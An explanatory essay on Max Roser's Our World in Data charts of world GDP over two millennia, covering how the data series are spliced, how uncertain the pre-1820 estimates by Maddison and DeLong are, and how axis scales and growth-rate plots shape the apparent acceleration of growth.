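# Max Roser's charts of world GDP and its growth at Our World in Data

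## What do the charts show, and how are they put together?

"Global GDP over the long run" is a line chart of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) over the past two thousand years. GDP is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. The chart appears on Our World in Data, a free website about long-run changes in living conditions, founded by the University of Oxford economist Max Roser. Older copies are titled "World GDP over the last two millennia". Many people know the history of economic growth mainly through this chart, and some writers on the risks of advanced AI now use it to argue about how growth may change.

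The current version, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026), runs from the year 1 to 2025. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the line stays near the bottom for about eighteen centuries, rises a little in the nineteenth and then climbs steeply. The World Bank puts world output at about $60 trillion in 1990 and $180 trillion in 2025, so the last 35 years account for two-thirds of the chart's height. The early part is too flat for the eye to see any growth. HumanProgress, a website of the Cato Institute, gives $430 billion for 1500, $1.2 trillion for 1820 and more than $121 trillion for 2018. If the line were ten centimetres high in 2018, it would be one millimetre high in 1820 and about a third of a millimetre in 1500, which is less than the thickness of most drawn lines.

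Much of the line connects points that are far apart in time. Our World in Data's metadata for the chart list values for 51 years, 36 of them from 1990 to 2025. Five values are for years before 1820 (1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700), so a single segment covers the whole first millennium. There is no value between 1920 and 1940, so the Great Depression cannot show up as a dip.

### GDP and international dollars

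GDP counts value added, meaning what each producer adds to the inputs it buys, so that the flour in a loaf of bread does not count twice. According to an older version of Our World in Data's entry on economic growth, national accountants count food that a family grows and eats itself, but not the work of cooking it, teaching children at home or making minor household repairs. Counting home-grown food matters a great deal for earlier centuries, when much of what people produced never reached a market. Roser uses this rule to answer the common objection that low historical incomes only show how little people used money, since the estimates are supposed to include the harvest whether or not anyone sold it.

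The unit on the vertical axis is the international dollar, which adjusts for inflation and for price differences between countries, so that one dollar should buy the same amount everywhere. In an example from Roser's entry, the average Indian earned 72,000 rupees in 2011 and the average American $50,000. At the market exchange rate, the rupees came to $1,500, less than a thirtieth of the American income. Adjusting for India's much lower prices raises the Indian figure to 4,800 international dollars, about a tenth of the American income.

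The correction uses purchasing power parity rates, which measure how much local currency is needed to buy what one US dollar buys in the United States. The International Comparison Program calculates these from the prices of thousands of products, in rounds several years apart. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2024), a companion chart of income per person, lists the latest rounds as 2011, 2017 and 2021. Those three years are also the price years of successive versions of the chart.

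We cannot use such a unit to price something that did not exist at the time. Roser's example is Nathan Rothschild, who was probably the richest man in the world when he died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics now cure cheaply.

### Joining three sources

No single source covers the whole period, so the site joins three, rescaling each older series to match the newer one at a shared year. Figures from 1990 onward come from the World Bank, whose data with both price adjustments start that year. Those for 1820 to 1990 come from the Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of Angus Maddison, a British economic historian who spent decades reconstructing past GDP and died in 2010. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries, but its world and regional totals start in 1820, so for earlier years the site uses the last database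 Maddison himself released, in 2010.

These sources use different units. The World Bank series is in 2021 prices. The Maddison Project uses 2011 prices, with a mixture of 2011 and 1990 purchasing power rates for the historical part, according to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024). Maddison used 1990 prices. Joining the three series without converting them would create false jumps in 1820 and 1990.

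Write W for the World Bank's figures, P for the Maddison Project's and M for Maddison's own. The charted value Y for a year t is then:

- from 1990 on: Y(t) = W(t)
- from 1820 to 1990: Y(t) = W(1990) × P(t) / P(1990)
- before 1820: Y(t) = Y(1820) × M(t) / M(1820)

The chart's 2017 version, which is in 2011 prices, gets its value for 1500 by multiplying its 1820 value by the ratio of Maddison's estimates for the two years. Maddison puts world output at about $248 billion in 1500 and $694 billion in 1820, in 1990 international dollars, which gives a ratio of 0.357. The chart's 1820 value is about $1.2 trillion, the figure HumanProgress also gives, so its value for 1500 is roughly $430 billion.

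The splice preserves Maddison's growth rate, so output rises 2.8-fold between 1500 and 1820 in both his table and the chart, or about 0.3% a year. It raises output in 1500 from $248 billion to $430 billion because it multiplies all of Maddison's values by the same factor, about 1.73. The higher figure is his old estimate rescaled to a newer price year, and nobody has revalued the harvests of 1500 at modern prices.

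Because the splice keeps the old growth rates, a revision of the World Bank's 1990 figure moves every earlier value on the chart by the same percentage, back to the year 1, even if there is no new historical evidence. A growth rate for the whole world also depends on how much weight each country gets, and those weights depend on the purchasing power rates. Keeping the old growth rates therefore keeps the old weights, so the historical part of a chart in "2021 prices" still relies on older comparisons between countries.

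The site also rounds its values for years before 1990 to the nearest million dollars "to address uncertainty in the underlying data". The figure for 1500 still has six digits after this rounding, so the rounding seems to convey little of that uncertainty.

### The versions

The way the chart joins its sources has changed over the years, and so has the year whose prices it uses. The 2017 version joined them at a single point, 1990. It used World Bank figures from that year on and extended the series back with Maddison's growth rates, according to Our World in Data's dataset note, *World GDP In 2011 Int $*. The Kaggle user willianoliveiragibin reposted that table under the chart's old name, *World GDP Over The Last 1700-2015*. The copy has 76 rows, more than the 51 years in the present version.

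Our World in Data's *Global GDP In The Last Millennia (2022)* already includes the second joint, at 1820. It describes the three-part procedure and uses 2017 prices. In May 2024 the site adopted the 2023 release of the Maddison Project, at first keeping the 2017 prices, with data to 2022. By November 2025 its archived copy used 2021 prices and ran to 2024. The change to 2021 prices therefore came before the July 2026 update, which extended the line to 2025 with new World Bank data.

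World output in 2018 is about $121 trillion in HumanProgress's figures and about $148 trillion, more than a fifth higher, in the World Bank's current series. Most of the gap comes from a change of units, so a dollar figure quoted from one of these charts means little without its price year.

### Output per person, and the question of DeLong

The site has several similar-looking charts of GDP per capita (GDP divided by population), which people confuse with the chart of total output. The companion chart mentioned above uses the same three sources and the same splice as the total output chart. But Our World in Data's *History's hockey stick* (2026) uses only the 2018 release of the Maddison Project, in 2011 dollars, and stops in 2018. Our World in Data keeps a second copy of it with a ratio (logarithmic) scale.

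Total world output can rise because people become richer or because there are more of them. Roser's entry separates the two effects for the years since 1950. By 2016 average income had grown 4.4-fold and world population almost 3-fold, so the world economy had grown about 13-fold. In Maddison's figures for 1500 to 1820, by contrast, population growth accounts for most of the 2.8-fold rise in output. World population grew about 2.4-fold over that period, while income per person rose by less than a fifth.

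The documentation for the total-GDP chart from 2017 to 2026 lists only the World Bank and Maddison's work, in its original or continued form, as sources. Roser's older entry lists the same sources for the chart. Descriptions of the chart often wrongly also credit J. Bradford DeLong, a Berkeley economist who in 1998 published estimates of world GDP going back a million years.

Roser did, however, use DeLong's data in another chart. In 2016 the Peruvian website Lampadia published a translation of an early version of his entry in *La democracia y el capitalismo crearon un nuevo mundo*. One chart showed GDP per capita over the last 1,002,000 years, and a footnote gives its source as DeLong's "preferred" series. On those figures, average annual income stayed below $200 before 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000, in 1990 international dollars. Roser explained that spacing the years equally would have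 made the line practically a right angle, so he spaced them unevenly, and he conceded that this was a less accurate way to show the data.

The other long-run charts in that entry used Maddison's data. One covered world regions from the year 1, and another, from the blog Visualizing Economics, covered the last two thousand years. Roser kept Maddison's estimates separate from DeLong's, and their levels would not have matched. Maddison put Western Europe at $772 per person in 1500, several times DeLong's average for the world.

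So the usual credit line probably merges two charts that once stood on the same page. DeLong's paper may have added to the confusion, since he set out to extend Maddison's estimates backward from 1820, as the reprint at Equitable Growth shows. DeLong has nine estimates between the years 1 and 1000, and Our World in Data's chart has none, so a reader who believes the chart includes his estimates will think the flat line rests on more evidence than it does.

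### What Roser concludes

In the older entry, Roser concludes from these charts that only one event in economic history really mattered, the start of economic growth. Before it, the average person was very poor and stayed so for centuries. Incomes in the richest countries then multiplied within a few generations.

Roser's main evidence comes from England, where average income between 1270 and 1650 was about £1,051 a year in today's prices. In the United Kingdom it is now over £30,000, a 29-fold increase. Roser acknowledges that several economies had earlier spells of growth, but the first to last began in England and Holland in the seventeenth century.

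The chart of world output cannot establish this by itself. It has only one value for 1600 and one for 1700, so it can't show changes within that century. It also doesn't distinguish population growth from rising income per person, and Roser's argument depends on that difference. He holds that the economy before growth was Malthusian, a term named after Thomas Malthus, who wrote about population in 1798. In this account, better techniques raised living standards until the population caught up, which left more people living at the old standard. The evidence for this comes from the English series and from work by Ashraf and Galor, who found that in the year 1500, regions with more productive land had denser populations but not higher incomes.

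Roser's second conclusion from this is that growth turned the world economy from a zero-sum game, where one person's gain is another's loss, into a positive-sum one. His starkest example of the zero-sum economy is the Black Death. England's population fell from 8 million to 4.3 million in the three years after 1348, and the survivors' incomes rose by around a third because they could give up the poorest land and farm the best.

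"Zero-sum" is a little too strong for what these numbers show. If England had been dividing up a fixed output, the loss of almost half the population would have raised incomes by 86%. Incomes rose by only a third, so total output fell by more than a quarter, because the people who died had been producing some of it. Roser's figures support the weaker claim that extra people added less to output than they took from it on average, which is enough for more births to mean lower incomes.

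The positive-sum part of the argument is better supported, and Roser uses the period since 1950 to make it. World income per person was about $3,300 in 1950. If output had stayed the same while the population tripled, the average would have fallen to $1,100. Instead, it rose to over $14,500 by 2016.

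## How well are the early figures known?

All five values before 1820 on Our World in Data's chart come from Maddison's own database. He had no record of output in any of those years for much of the world, so he made assumptions, which he stated. Brezis (2001), an economist who reviewed his book *The World Economy*, quotes several. Maddison assumed that income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820. For the Americas and the territory of the former Soviet Union, he assumed an income of about $400 a year, in 1990 international dollars, throughout the first millennium. He took that to be bare subsistence. The chart's line is nearly flat over its first thousand years partly because Maddison assumed that incomes did not grow.

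The researchers who took over the database after Maddison's death now grade its figures. Bolt and van Zanden (2013), in *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, use four grades: official statistics, historical estimates that use similar methods and a broad range of data, estimates from indirect proxies, and "guestimates", which they print in red. They considered publishing margins of error instead, but decided these would also be subjective and would look more objective than they were.

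### A figure for Roman Egypt

The Maddison Project's latest release gives Egypt a GDP per capita of $1,116 in the year 1, in 2011 dollars. An essay in the magazine Asterisk traces this figure to a single paper, Scheidel and Friesen's *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (2009), which estimates the income of the whole Roman Empire around the year 150. Its only documentary series of wheat prices comes from Egypt. Its evidence for the wages of unskilled workers comes from two groups of papyri and a price edict that the emperor Diocletian issued in 301. In all three, a day's pay was worth between 3.6 and 3.8 kilograms of wheat.

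Cash prices varied so much across the empire that Scheidel and Friesen did most of their sums in wheat. At Egyptian prices, the cheapest food, clothing, heating and shelter that would keep a person alive cost the equivalent of 335 kilograms of wheat a year, or 390 with taxes and investment. They assumed that unskilled rural families lived on 30% more than the 335 kilograms, or 436 kilograms per person. In six later pre-industrial economies, from Byzantium around 1000 to China in 1880, such families typically had about 64% of the average income. Dividing 436 by 0.64 gives an average Roman income of about 680 kilograms. Adding up likely consumption gave them 620 kilograms, and adding up wages and elite incomes gave 490 to 600, which they treat as a lower limit.

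To turn wheat into dollars, they set their 390 kilograms equal to Maddison's $400:

- 680 / 390 × $400 ≈ $700

Other scholars put subsistence at as little as $350, which would make the Roman average about $610. Bolt and van Zanden then gave each province a figure within a range of $600 to $800. Italy got $800, while France, Belgium and Spain got $600 because they were recent conquests. Egypt got $700, as did Greece, Turkey and Iraq. The database enters Egypt's figure, $1,116 in 2011 dollars, under the year 1, about a century and a half before the period Scheidel and Friesen were writing about.

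Scheidel and Friesen call their work "controlled conjecture" and think their total is unlikely to be wrong by more than 20%. That seems fair for the estimate in wheat, where several methods give similar answers. The dollar figure is less certain because it also depends on valuing subsistence at $400. If subsistence were valued at $700, the same 680 kilograms would come to about $1,220.

Our World in Data's line does not use this estimate. Maddison's own Roman calculation, from 2007, was cruder. Scheidel and Friesen show that it values wheat at about three sesterces a *modius* (6.55 kilograms), a price from Tacitus, who wrote that Nero cut the price in the city of Rome to that level after the fire of 64. Maddison applied this emergency price from one city to an empire of 44 million people.

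### Clark's attack on the $400

The economic historian Gregory Clark reviewed Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy* in 2009. In the short version of the review, *A. Maddison*, Clark called all the numbers for years before 1820 "fictions". In the longer version, which Asterisk quotes, he compared them to the relics peddled around medieval Europe. Of Maddison's 27 income figures for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450, and Clark could find no explanation for why subsistence should be $400.

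Clark also thought Maddison's figure of $400 a head was far too low. At 1990 American prices, $400 a year bought about three-quarters of a kilogram of white bread a day, or 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left over for clothes or fuel. Modern foragers and shifting cultivators eat a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it meat. In a society living on $400 a head, an unskilled worker would have earned about 1.5 kilograms of bread a day, but English labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kilograms in 1209 and 9 in the 1440s. Clark's skeletal evidence also suggests that the figure is too low. Men in societies from the year 1000 and earlier had a median height of 166 centimetres, while Englishmen in 1820, more than four times as rich by Maddison's figures, averaged 168.

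If Clark is right, people before 1820 were richer than the chart implies, and their incomes grew more slowly or not at all. He points out that if Maddison had used a subsistence level of $700, he would have found no growth between the year 1 and 1820. This is a serious objection to Maddison's account of slow European progress from the year 1000 onward, but it does little to weaken the contrast between the periods before and after 1820.

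Wages are also an imperfect guide to GDP, because output per person can rise while daily pay stays the same if people work more days. Some historians think this happened in England, though Clark says there is minimal direct evidence for it. Each side accuses the other of substituting theory for evidence. In *The Malthus delusion*, a response to an earlier book of Clark's, Persson defended Maddison's "painstaking efforts" and accused Clark of dismissing them because they did not fit his Malthusian theory.

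The best reply to Clark is that an explicit guess gives other people something to correct. Bolt and van Zanden describe this as Maddison's deliberate strategy. He published numbers without a solid basis and expected scholars to prove him wrong, which they did. Maddison put Western Europe's income per person in 1500 at $771, and newer work suggests $1,200 or more. For Britain, estimates by Stephen Broadberry and co-authors replaced Maddison's in 2015, according to Asterisk. An earlier version of that research, which Bolt and van Zanden used, puts England's income per person at about $900 around 1300, well above subsistence. It still shows income more than doubling by 1800, so it only partly supports Clark.

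Brezis had also defended Maddison's guesses as the start of a process of trial and error, but worried that a first guess might influence all the later ones. The early section of Our World in Data's chart still uses the 2010 database, so it includes none of these corrections.

Our World in Data defends such data in its older entry on economic growth. It concedes that some of Maddison's estimates were "more crude" than others, and stresses the extensive work that research teams have since put into particular countries, such as England over the last seven centuries. That work is a good reason to trust the English series from 1270, but it provides little support for estimates of the whole world's GDP in the year 1.

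### DeLong's million years

Charts that begin long before the year 1 often use DeLong's estimates. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied world population by income per person, taking the population figures from the economist Michael Kremer. He used Maddison's figures for income after 1820 and inferred earlier income from how fast the population was growing.

Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. The fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit. DeLong assumed the same relation held in earlier times, because people with more food raise more children, and used it to estimate incomes in those times from population growth. The table shows some of the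 results, in 1990 international dollars.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person, without new goods | World GDP, without new goods (billions) | World GDP, DeLong's preferred series (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | $340 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $344 | $1.38 | $0.37 |
| 1 | 170 | $404 | $68.65 | $18.50 |
| 1300 | 360 | $331 | $119.06 | $32.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $217.64 | $58.67 |
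| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650.11 | $175.24 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $38,281.97 | $41,016.69 |

From one million BC to the year 1, population rises 1,360-fold and income per person by less than a fifth. The curve of prehistoric world GDP is therefore almost exactly a population curve, and the
small remainder is derived from the same population figures. One odd result is that the average person in 1300 comes out slightly poorer than the average person a million years earlier, because Kremer gives the same population for 1200, 1250 and 1300. The relation's close fit is little support for these early estimates, since it describes a little over a century of data and DeLong applies it to ten thousand centuries. DeLong himself says the relation broke down after the Second World War.

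In a later reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), DeLong wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" from slow population growth. He argued that most people must have been close to hunger, because world population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to 1345, while well-fed settlers in the Americas roughly doubled their numbers every generation. As a check, he cited skeletons showing that pre-industrial men averaged 63 inches, or 160 centimetres.

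In *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a Book and Sword blog post from the mid-2010s with many later additions, an ancient historian disputes both steps. The post argues that pre-industrial societies limited births in various ways, so slow population growth need not mean hunger. It also puts the typical height of men in premodern Europe and the Mediterranean at 165 to 170 centimetres, which agrees with Clark's median but not DeLong's. I find the objection about births more damaging, because all of DeLong's income estimates before 1820 depend on a stable link between food and population growth.

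The population figures are poor too. Kremer relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and Maddison used it extensively for the years before 1500. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) shows that most of the atlas's early figures are little more than guesses. The atlas gives 35% of countries the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected, so a smooth rising curve in the data reflects their assumption. Because Maddison and DeLong share this source, their agreement on early growth is not independent confirmation.

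### New goods and old prices

DeLong's preferred series also adjusts for goods that did not exist in 1800. He estimated that such goods account for about three-quarters of today's spending. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods. If the older kinds are a quarter of the total, the number of kinds has grown fourfold, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He in effect called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", and he published a second series without the adjustment.

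World GDP rises about 2,200-fold between the years 1 and 2000 in DeLong's preferred series, and about 560-fold without the adjustment. Because DeLong fixed the level of income in 1990, most of the difference appears as lower figures for the past. The adjustment lowers average income in the year 1 from $404 to $109, about a quarter of what Maddison thought a person needed to survive. The lower figure makes sense only as a statement about how little choice of goods people had, because they could not have lived on so little food.

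Some adjustment of this kind seems necessary. William Nordhaus, whose work inspired DeLong's, studied the price of light, and Asterisk summarises his results. A tallow candle in 1800 gave about 22 lumen-hours of light per 1,000 British thermal units of energy, only a quarter more than a Roman oil lamp. A fluorescent bulb in 1992 gave about 20,000. The working time an average person needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours fell from 5.4 hours to under half a second. By standard figures, American real wages rose about 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. When Nordhaus allowed for improvements in products, he got a rise of about 40-fold on cautious assumptions and 190-fold on bolder ones. That is 3 to 15 times the standard rise, so DeLong's factor of four is near the low end.

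In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, a dataset comparison for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Toby Newberry preferred DeLong's series without new goods because the factor of four was openly arbitrary and because people get used to abundance. The first reason is sound, but the second would also justify leaving bread out of GDP, which nobody does, since people get used to having more bread too. Newberry rejected the series that follows Maddison's assumptions because it presupposes most of the answer, but DeLong's Malthusian assumption does much the same.

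New goods are one case of a wider problem with prices. The Maddison Project compares countries' incomes in a few modern years and projects the results back using growth rates. This assumes that the "underlying price structure of every nation's economy remains fixed over time", as the paper behind the latest release puts it in a passage quoted by Asterisk. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, complained that the project practically ignored this problem. The project's researchers have since worked on it. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018), in *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, acknowledged that other estimates of relative income often differ markedly from Maddison's projections. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, kept 1990 as the main basis for comparison and added 2011 for recent decades. They also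 added a comparison of the United States and Britain in 1909, but no similar comparison exists for the Roman Empire.

More research may not solve this. In 2010 the economists Angus Deaton and Alan Heston wrote that parts of comparing prices between countries today are "close to being impossible in theory" and that better data would not help. Fewer than 10% of people in rural Malawi had electricity in 2011, so no single basket of goods represents both their spending and an American household's. Comparing a Roman household with a modern one is harder still. The *Book and Sword* post makes a similar point about DeLong's table, which has foragers in 10,000 BC almost as well off as the average person in the year 1. A forager owned a handful of things made of stone, wood or hide, while someone in Augustan Italy might live in a brick house with several boxes of goods from specialist workshops. But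 the forager may have eaten better, so it is hard to see how one number could rank the two.

### What survives large errors

Doubling Maddison's estimate of world output in 1500 would move the chart's line by less than its own thickness, and the rise since 1800 would look the same.

The rise in average income since 1800 is too large to be explained by errors in the early figures. In DeLong's series without new goods, average income goes from $722 in 1800 to $6,103 in 2000. If there had been no increase, the average person in 1800 would have had more than twice the average income in Holland, then one of the richest places in the world, which Bolt and van Zanden put at $2,600. The newer country studies find growth in some places before 1820, but GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from the Groningen centre that maintains the database, still dates the acceleration of the world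 economy to after that year. The growth in total world output since 1800 is less certain, with DeLong's two series giving 59-fold and 234-fold increases.

The figures are too uncertain to show small differences in growth before 1500, such as whether the world economy grew a little faster after the year 1000 than before it. Newberry quotes an uncertainty range of 75% for world population in the year 1, from the makers of a widely used historical database. Applied to Kremer's estimate of 170 million, that gives a range of about 40 million to 300 million. Kremer has 265 million for the year 1000, so even if that figure is exactly right, the population could have grown sixfold over the millennium or shrunk slightly. Estimates of income per person add further error.

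## How do the scale and the growth rate change the picture?

The shape of a growth chart depends on its axes as well as its data. The table illustrates this with DeLong's series without new goods, because it covers the years 1 to 2000 in one unit, 1990 international dollars. It shows how high seven of the values would sit on two charts, each 100 millimetres tall. The linear axis ends at the value for 2000. The logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, runs from 10 billion to 100,000 billion, so every tenfold rise takes up 25 millimetres.

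| Year | World GDP (billions) | Height on the linear axis (mm) | Height on the logarithmic axis (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $69 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 1000 | $131 | 0.3 | 28 |
| 1500 | $218 | 0.6 | 33 |
| 1800 | $650 | 1.7 | 45 |
| 1900 | $2,052 | 5.4 | 58 |
| 1950 | $5,379 | 14 | 68 |
| 2000 | $38,282 | 100 | 90 |

### Linear and logarithmic axes

It is hard to tell from the linear chart whether growth sped up, because an economy that had always grown at 2% a year would look much the same. The world economy of 1800 stands 1.7 mm above zero. Two hundred years before the end of the chart, the 2% economy would have 1 / 1.02^200, or 1.9%, of its final size, and so would stand 1.9 mm high. Its line would also seem to run along the bottom for centuries and then take off. The two curves differ in between, since the 2% economy stands at 14 mm in 1900, but few people know by eye what constant growth should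 look like.

A second linear chart with an earlier end date would help show that growth in DeLong's series was not constant, because a curve of constant growth has the same shape wherever it ends. If his series ended in 1800, at the full height of 100 mm, the curve would be 33 mm high in 1500 and 11 mm high in the year 1. The curve for the economy growing 2% a year would be less than 0.3 mm high three centuries before the end.

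We can also tell from arithmetic that growth must have been far slower than modern rates for most of history, however poor the early data are. If world output had always grown at 2% a year to reach DeLong's $38 trillion in 2000, the whole world would have produced only about $400 in the year 720, which is Maddison's subsistence figure for one person.

A logarithmic axis makes the acceleration visible in a single chart. If output Y grows at a constant rate g, then:

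- log Y(t) = log Y(0) + t × log(1 + g)

On a logarithmic axis, growth at a constant rate g appears as a straight line whose slope depends only on g, so an upward bend means that growth has accelerated. DeLong's line climbs 7 mm in the first thousand years and 21 mm in the last fifty. It still has the hockey-stick shape on this axis, but the bend is gentler than on a linear one.

The logarithmic axis is worse for judging amounts. Annual world output rose by about $33 trillion between 1950 and 2000, about fifty times the output of 1800, but the line climbs less than it does between the years 1 and 1800. The axis also makes errors in the early data more visible. Doubling the estimate for any year moves the line by 7.5 mm. If the true figure for the year 1 were twice DeLong's, the line's climb over the first millennium would disappear.

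The choice of quantity also affects whether the line bends. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that GDP per capita in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in total world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. On a logarithmic axis, the line for income per person in a leading country is therefore roughly straight over the period in which the line for total world output bends most.

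### DeLong's own plot

DeLong drew his series on two logarithmic axes. The vertical axis runs from $0.01 billion to $100,000 billion, and the horizontal axis measures years before the present, with marks at 1, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and 100,000,000. He presumably made the time axis logarithmic because his estimates cover a million years, and on an evenly spaced axis the last two thousand years would take up about a five-hundredth of the width.

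DeLong's plot also puts time on a logarithmic scale, measured back from the present. If we take 2000 as the present, the eighteen centuries from the year 1 to 1800 get the same width as the 180 years from 1800 to 1980, because both spans end ten times closer to the present than they began. World output rose 9.5-fold over the longer span and 31-fold over the shorter one. The average growth rate rose about fifteenfold, from 0.13% to 1.9% a year, but the sharp bend in the line nearly vanishes because the slope increases by only about half.

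Because both axes of this plot are logarithmic, a straight line means that output is multiplied by the same factor each time the distance to the present shrinks tenfold. This requires the growth rate to keep rising, which is called superexponential growth. If only the vertical axis were logarithmic, a straight line would mean exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate. On this plot, exponential growth rises steeply and then levels off near the present, so a reader could easily mistake it for a slowdown.

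The shape of the line also depends on which date is chosen as "the present". A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the present lies infinitely far along it, and a line that stayed straight forever would reach infinite output at that date. Some researchers fit models that extrapolate the acceleration, but the nearly straight line in this plot does not by itself justify doing so.

### From levels to growth rates

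The most direct way to look for acceleration is to plot the growth rate itself. Constant growth is then a horizontal line. For two benchmark years t₁ and t₂, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, the average annual growth rate g and the doubling time T are:

- g = (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1 / (t₂ − t₁)) − 1
- T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Between 1500 and 1800, for example, DeLong's world output rose 2.99-fold. The 300th root of 2.99 is 1.00365, so growth averaged 0.37% a year.

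| Period | Output multiplied by | Average growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 1.9 | 0.065% | 1,070 |
| 1000–1500 | 1.7 | 0.10% | 680 |
| 1500–1800 | 3.0 | 0.37% | 190 |
| 1800–1900 | 3.2 | 1.2% | 60 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.6 | 1.9% | 36 |
| 1950–2000 | 7.1 | 4.0% | 18 |

The growth rate rises in every row, and the doubling time falls from over a thousand years to 18. DeLong's adjustment for new goods would make the acceleration around 1800 sharper. It lowers every value up to 1800 by the same factor, so earlier growth rates stay the same, but nineteenth-century growth rises from 1.2% to 1.9% a year.

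The formula uses only the first and last values of each period, so the average rate doesn't reflect what happened in between. Free Range Stats' *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates this with income per person in nine countries since 1900. Most of its charts compare the actual path with a dashed line that joins the first and last values and shows constant growth at the average rate. The actual paths show a boom in the United States and a loss in Denmark during the Second World War, and a catastrophe in China during the Great Leap Forward, none of which appear in the dashed lines.

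For earlier centuries, a thousand-year average can hide large changes in growth. In DeLong's own table, world output grew by 0.22% a year between 800 and 900, more than three times the thousand-year average and faster than the average for 1000 to 1500. Output then fell by 19% between 1100 and 1300, and grew by 0.58% a year from 1300 to 1340, almost as fast as in the second half of the eighteenth century. A chart with one value for 1000 to 1500 doesn't show that fall or the growth that followed it.

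However, adding the intermediate dates would not necessarily make the chart more accurate, because long averages hide errors in the estimates as well as real plagues and collapses. The fall before 1300 comes entirely from DeLong's inferred incomes, since population rose. In his figures for the period of the Black Death, population falls from 370 million in 1340 to 350 million in 1400, yet world output rises by 11%, because fast population growth after 1400 gives that year a high inferred income.

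The periods in the table get shorter as the data improve, so the growth rates are less comparable than they look. A century of fast growth followed by a century of decline would not show in the first row, which covers 999 years, but a fifty-year boom after 1900 has its own row. Still, no plausible correction would bring growth in the first millennium near modern rates. Even at 1% a year, world output would have multiplied about 20,000-fold over that period.

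### The slowdown since the 1960s

World growth has been slower since the 1960s, although the table's last row, which combines several decades, suggests that it was still speeding up in 2000. On DeLong's figures, world output grew by 4.6% a year in the 1950s, 5.2% in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s, 3.2% in the 1980s and 3.3% in the 1990s. (The last figure is partly a forecast, because he published in 1998.) The World Bank totals on Our World in Data's chart imply 3.2% a year from 1990 to 2025. The world economy doubles in about 14 years at the pace of the 1960s and in about 22 at the recent pace.

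This is partly because population growth slowed. It peaked at 2.1% a year worldwide in 1968 and had halved by the time Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the long-run data. But that explains little of the initial drop. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, population growth fell only from 2.0% to 1.7% a year in DeLong's table, while growth in income per person fell from 3.0% to 1.6%.

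People who accept these data disagree about whether they show a continuing decline. Jabberwocking's *Raw data*, a blog post with a chart of yearly world growth, concludes that growth has been slowing for 60 years. Several commenters objected that growth was just somewhat higher in the 1960s and looks flat on average after the 1973 oil crisis. The decade averages mostly support the commenters, since nearly all the decline had happened by the 1980s, but on either view growth stopped accelerating half a century ago.

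Our World in Data's own growth-rate charts cover only the recent past, after growth had accelerated. *Annual growth of GDP per capita* (2026) uses World Bank figures for 1961 to 2024. *Annual GDP growth* (2026) also relies on the World Bank, and a chart in *We now show the latest GDP growth projections from the IMF* covers the United States, China, Germany and Japan from 2000 to 2030. The site's famous long-run chart shows levels of GDP, and the charts of growth rates over thousands of years come from other people.

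One of these is on Wikimedia Commons, the media library that serves Wikipedia. Throwaway3 (2012), in *Annual Gross World Product Growth 1,000,000-2011 DeLong*, calculated average growth between DeLong's estimates and added a 2011 figure from the CIA World Factbook, corrected for consumer prices. The last growth rate on the plot, for 2000 to 2011, therefore depends on two sources whose estimates of the size of the world economy may differ. If they differed by 20% for the same year, the rate would be off by about 1.7 percentage points, a large error when the rate itself is only a few per cent.

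A chart on the Effective Altruism Forum uses DeLong's figures for the years before 1960 and World Bank figures for 1960 to 2021. The marks on its horizontal axis are evenly spaced, and world output doubles from each mark to the next. Output doubled about three times between the years 1 and 1800 and almost six times in the next two centuries, so the recent period takes up most of the chart's width and its slowdown is easy to see.

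The final growth rate in that chart was chosen to be 2.65%, the average for 2015 to 2022. The average for 2020 to 2022 alone was 2.01%, which the author considered too low because of the pandemic recession. The latest doubling, from 1997 to 2021, works out at 2.9% a year. These rates are all well below DeLong's 4.0% for 1950 to 2000, but some of the gap probably comes from weighting countries differently. Because the World Bank's price-adjusted figures start in 1990, a series that starts in 1960 has to weight countries by market exchange rates. This gives less weight to poorer countries such as India and China, which have recently grown fast.

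### How people read these graphs

No experiment seems to have tested how people read charts of GDP. The closest evidence comes mainly from the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers printed graphs of cases and deaths on both linear and logarithmic axes.

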